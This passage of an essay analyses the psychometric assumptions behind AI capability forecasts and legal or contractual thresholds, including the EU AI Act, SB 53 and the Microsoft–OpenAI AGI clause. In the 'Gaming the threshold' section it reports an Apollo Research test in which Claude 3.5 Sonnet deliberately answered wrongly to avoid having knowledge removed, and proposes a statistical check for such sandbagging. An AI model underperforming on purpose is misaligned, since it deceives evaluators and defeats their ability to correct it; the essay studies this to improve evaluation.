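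Even within software and research, the gap may be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from Epoch Capabilities Index scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

A forecaster could correct for a constant 33-fold gap. It amounts to about five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmark by roughly 18 months at the recent pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing and no fixed correction will work. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for a long-term trend, but it concerns the step from benchmark results to real work, which matters most for forecasts of automation.

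### The seven assumptions

| Assumption | If it fails, a forecast of AI progress is |
|---|---|
| One general factor | Less certain, if it uses one index to predict other abilities. Broken, if the relation between them changes. |
| The factor is a real ability | Intact |
| Human parts list | Intact, unless the outcome is a score on that list |
| Labels are accurate | Intact for the test itself. Broken, if only the label connects the test to real work. |
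| Same test for people and machines | Intact for trends among AI systems. Broken, if the outcome is exceeding people in an ability. |
| Culturally neutral | Less certain for use in other languages and countries |
| Scores have units | Less certain, because the date depends on the assumed curve |

A forecast can be sound even if several psychometric assumptions are false. Someone predicting next year's FrontierMath record needs only past scores and a sensible curve. The prediction doesn't depend on whether the problems measure reasoning or whether people find the same ones difficult.

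METR's method assumes only that tasks are harder for AI, on average, when they take people longer, not that people and machines find the same tasks difficult. Where that pattern fails, as it nearly does for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, a forecaster can fit a different curve. Fitting a different curve wouldn't help with a prediction that AI will reason better than most people by 2028, because without measurement invariance nobody could tell in 2028 whether the prediction had come true.

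Cultural bias in tests mostly affects forecasts of when a capability will become useful to particular groups of people. A forecast based on English tests may be right for English speakers but too early for Hausa speakers. Tracking trends separately for each language would fix this, but evaluators have not been collecting the necessary scores.

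## What the critiques do to capability thresholds

A capability threshold leads to a decision, such as holding back a product or ending a contract, that may be hard to undo. A wrong forecast is easier to correct, because the forecaster can publish a new date next month. Whoever sets the cut score, the score at which the decision changes, has to accept some false alarms and some misses. The cut score also gives anyone who dislikes the likely result a reason to influence the test.

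### A rigid limit of 70

The closest human case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hall v. Florida* (2014). In 2002 the Court had barred states from executing people with intellectual disability, which doctors diagnose from low intellectual functioning, difficulty managing daily life, and onset during childhood. Florida's courts would consider evidence about a prisoner's daily life only if he had an IQ score of 70 or below. Freddie Lee Hall, whom Florida had sentenced to death for murder, had a score of 71.

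Florida's rule ignored measurement error. The standard error of measurement (SEM), or typical error in a score, is the standard deviation times √(1 − reliability). For an IQ test with a reliability of 0.95, it is 3.4 points. The 95% margin is about 6.6 points either way, so a score of 71 is compatible with a true score anywhere from 64 to 78. The Court used a margin of five points and ruled five to four that states must let a prisoner whose score falls within it present other evidence.

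Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, pointed out that the error varies between tests, and that the SEM of Hall's most recent test was only 2.16 points. Florida also allowed prisoners to take several tests, and the scores it accepted for Hall were 71, 72, 73 and 80. Finally, a state may require a prisoner to prove that he is more likely than not disabled. By Alito's method, a score of 71 with an SEM of 2.16 leaves about a 32% chance that the true score is 70 or lower.

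That 32% would be decisive if IQ were the only evidence, but school records and testimony about Hall's life could have changed the estimate, and Florida's rule kept courts from considering them. Alito replied that evidence about daily life belonged to a separate requirement and couldn't make up for failing the first one. His stronger argument was that statistics can't determine how much certainty the law should demand.

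Having several scores doesn't remove the problem. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), an Alabama prisoner had five IQ scores between 72 and 78. Their median was 74 and their average 74.6, but the margin of error around the lowest score extended down to 69. Alabama suggested several ways of combining the scores, including the median, the average and the highest score. The Court dismissed the case in May without choosing a method. AI evaluators face the same choice whenever a model takes more than one test of the same ability.

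### What each error costs

The right cut score depends on which mistake is worse, and by how much. If missing a dangerous system is nine times as bad as restricting a safe one, a regulator should act once the chance of danger exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose the test has an SEM of 3.4 and a system is dangerous if its true score is above 60. By Alito's method, the chance of danger reaches 10% at a measured score of 55.7, so that is the cut score. If a false alarm were nine times as bad as a miss, the cut score would be 64.3.

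The purpose of a rule therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes rules that guard against risk, where false alarms are acceptable, from public verdicts on whether AGI has arrived, where they are not.

AI evaluators can reduce random error more easily than psychologists can, by asking more questions. If a model's true success rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 questions and 2 points with 2,400. But extra questions don't correct for the effect of test conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored below an 80% limit on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and above it with another.

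### Compute, revenue and dangerous capabilities

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above that threshold may still not qualify if it lacks "significant generality", and some smaller models can qualify.

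Heavier duties apply under the law to models with "high-impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a model has these if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate models below that limit. A developer whose model exceeds the limit can argue that it isn't among the most capable, so exceeding the limit isn't conclusive, just as Hall's score shouldn't have been.

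High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Like an IQ score, this standard is norm-referenced, but its reference population is AI models. If the leading models all become more dangerous, an older model can drop out of the top group without becoming any safer. A fixed compute limit has a different weakness, because developers learn to reach the same capabilities with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a capability that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. The Commission can update the limit for such reasons.

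*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) would give the EU something close to a legal general factor. It suggests combining benchmarks into one score, with weights from a principal component analysis. Regulators would choose a reference model to set the cut score and would update the method every six months. The study appeared in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* from the European Commission's research centre, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

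This is a reasonable way to find the most capable models, because benchmark scores correlate strongly and a comparison with a reference model doesn't need equal units. It is much less suitable for finding dangerous ones. Suppose three benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.8, and a test of cyberattacks correlates with each at 0.2. The first principal component would give the cyberattack test about 36% of the weight it gives each of the other three, because tests that correlate more strongly with the rest get more weight.

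*A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring generality by combining scores from four cognitive domains, including quantitative and logical reasoning. This approach would also require a defensible list of abilities, as well as tests that measure the abilities they are named after.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also combines compute with a $500 million revenue threshold. Revenue shows which companies can afford to comply, but it is poor evidence of what a model can do. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, which leaves the difficult task of measuring those capabilities to the companies.

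Companies' safety frameworks mostly name specific dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one threshold was whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Testing this requires construct validity but not a theory of general intelligence. A model might outscore virologists on a multiple-choice exam and still give a novice little help in a laboratory. The inferences from exam scores to laboratory help and from laboratory help to harm each need evidence. Reynolds recommends recording each inference as supported, defeated or unresolved, without combining them into one score.

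### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

The best-known rule to use AGI itself as a trigger was in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the later changes, including the reported definition based on $100 billion in profit.

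Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October, OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. Verification would end the revenue-sharing agreement and Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's confidential research methods, a right that would otherwise expire in 2030. Microsoft's licence to models and products would last through 2032 either way and include models developed after AGI.

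In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. That seems right for the payments, but the announcement left open what happens to the research methods and whether the panel still has a role.

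| Rule | Trigger | Psychometric assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute, with generality or capability as a further test | None for compute. A general factor, if regulators rank models by one score. |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Compute and revenue | None |
| Company safety frameworks | A specific dangerous capability | The test measures that capability |
| Microsoft–OpenAI, October 2025 | A declaration of AGI, verified by a panel | Unclear, because the companies didn't publish the definition |
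| Microsoft–OpenAI payments, April 2026 | A date and a cap | None |

### An AGI Score as a legal limit

Suppose a law required a licence for any system with an AGI Score of at least 80%. A court could apply the law without any theory of intelligence, simply by adding up the points. But legislators would need nearly all the borrowed assumptions to explain why 80% should matter:

| Assumption | Does the 80% limit need it? | Result if it is false |
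|---|---|---|
| One general factor | Yes | Systems with the same total can pose very different risks |
| The factor is a real ability | No | No effect |
| Human parts list | Yes | The list can leave out abilities that matter in machines |
| Labels are accurate | Yes | The limit applies to systems that are merely good at the tests |
| Same test for people and machines | Yes, if 80% stands for nearly human ability | The comparison with people is misleading |
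| Culturally neutral | Partly | A system can be over the limit in English and under it in Hausa |
| Scores have units | Yes, to justify the total | The result depends on arbitrary weights |

Basing a threshold on the total score is the most serious problem for safety. A system could be expert at breaking into computers but score only 50% because it had no long-term memory and couldn't process sound, while a harmless assistant might score 85%. A law that set its threshold between those scores would require a licence for the assistant but not for the hacking system. Fourati's geometric mean could make this worse because it gives weak abilities more influence. A safety rule should depend on a system's most dangerous ability, even if it may be reasonable to judge competence by the weakest.

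Testing for each danger separately would solve this but cause more false alarms. If a safe model has a 5% chance of triggering each of ten independent tests, it has a 40% chance of triggering at least one. Requiring a second positive result on the same test would reduce that to about 2.5%, assuming the errors are independent. It would also miss a larger share of dangerous models, because a test that detects 90% of them in one run would detect only 81% in both runs.

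### Gaming the threshold

Developers usually have a reason to raise their models' scores, but a safety limit gives them a reason to keep scores low. If the limit applies to a total score, they can easily do this by removing any ability that counts toward it. For example, OpenAI could have lowered GPT-5's AGI Score from 57% to 51% by removing its ability to process sound, without making the model noticeably safer.

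Compute limits create similar incentives. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so it may stop just below that amount. A contract can give the two sides opposite incentives. Under the 2025 agreement, verification of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI had a reason to seek verification and Microsoft had a reason to resist it.

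In *Hall*, Alito cited a forensic psychology text for the point that high IQ scores deserve more trust than low ones, because people can deliberately score below their ability but not above it. An AI model's score can mislead in both directions, since the model may have memorised the answers or may deliberately fail. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, let Claude 3.5 Sonnet read that its developers would remove knowledge from it if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test. The model then deliberately gave wrong answers on the test.

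The same text treats a sharp, unexplained drop in IQ after imprisonment as possible evidence of faking. The general factor allows a similar check on AI. Suppose a model is two standard deviations above average on ordinary benchmarks, which correlate at 0.7 with a test of dangerous biology. Its expected score on the biology test is 1.4 standard deviations above average. If scores follow normal curves, it would score at or below average only about 2.5% of the time. A score that low might mean the developer removed dangerous biology from the training data, but an evaluator would have good reason to investigate.

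### Who writes, certifies and revises a definition

A technically sound threshold can still leave the decision to someone who profits from it. DAF-AGI, the framework in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, checks for this in two stages. The first grades an AGI definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- Competent people could agree on whether a system meets it.
- It requires breadth across different domains.
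- It makes clear whether the system must act autonomously.
- It specifies a standard or comparison group.
- Its results stay comparable over time.

The second stage is an ungraded audit of who controls the definition and who benefits from it. The framework doesn't combine the results into a total.

The AGI Score gets high marks for agreement, breadth and its comparison group, and partial marks for the other two. Some of these marks are too high, because different graders can arrive at different AGI Scores and the comparison with a "well-educated adult" isn't based on population norms, although the framework describes it that way. OpenAI's charter gets partial marks throughout.

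The framework also does not resolve construct validity or measurement invariance, so a definition can score highly and still measure the wrong thing. One person chose and graded the definitions, and nobody has yet tested whether others would give the same grades.

The audit is more useful for thresholds. Its questions apply as easily to a law as to a contract:

| Question | Microsoft–OpenAI, October 2025 | EU AI Act, high-impact models |
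|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rule? | The two companies | EU legislators |
| Who gains from the verdict? | OpenAI from a yes, Microsoft from a no | Developers, if their models are exempt |
| Who certifies the result? | OpenAI, then the panel | The Commission |
| Who can check or contest it? | The panel; no public appeal process | Developers, by submitting arguments |
| Who can revise the rule? | The two companies | The Commission can amend the thresholds |

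*Definitional alignment* uses the term "definition-takers" for countries that regulate AI by thresholds they didn't write. It argues that such a country can adopt a shared standard without losing control if it has the expertise to contest the standard and refuse revisions. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, could rewrite the clause in their agreement when it no longer suited them, but a country that had copied their definition into its laws would have had no say.

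### Whether a flawed threshold beats none

Every measurement has errors, and a flawed threshold is often still better than none. Suppose ten of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags seven of those ten along with nine of the 90 safe ones. If nobody would otherwise have checked, delaying nine safe models may be worth it to stop seven dangerous ones.

But a threshold can also replace a better check. Suppose developers had been running slower checks that caught eight of the ten, and then dropped them for every model that passed the official test. They would then miss three dangerous models instead of two. Florida's limit did similar damage, because a score of 71 kept courts from considering evidence they would otherwise have weighed.

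Legislators also have better options than an AGI Score. They could use compute to decide which models to examine, then have evaluators test those models for specific dangers and look more closely at borderline results. They would still have to decide how many safe models they are willing to delay for each dangerous one they stop.
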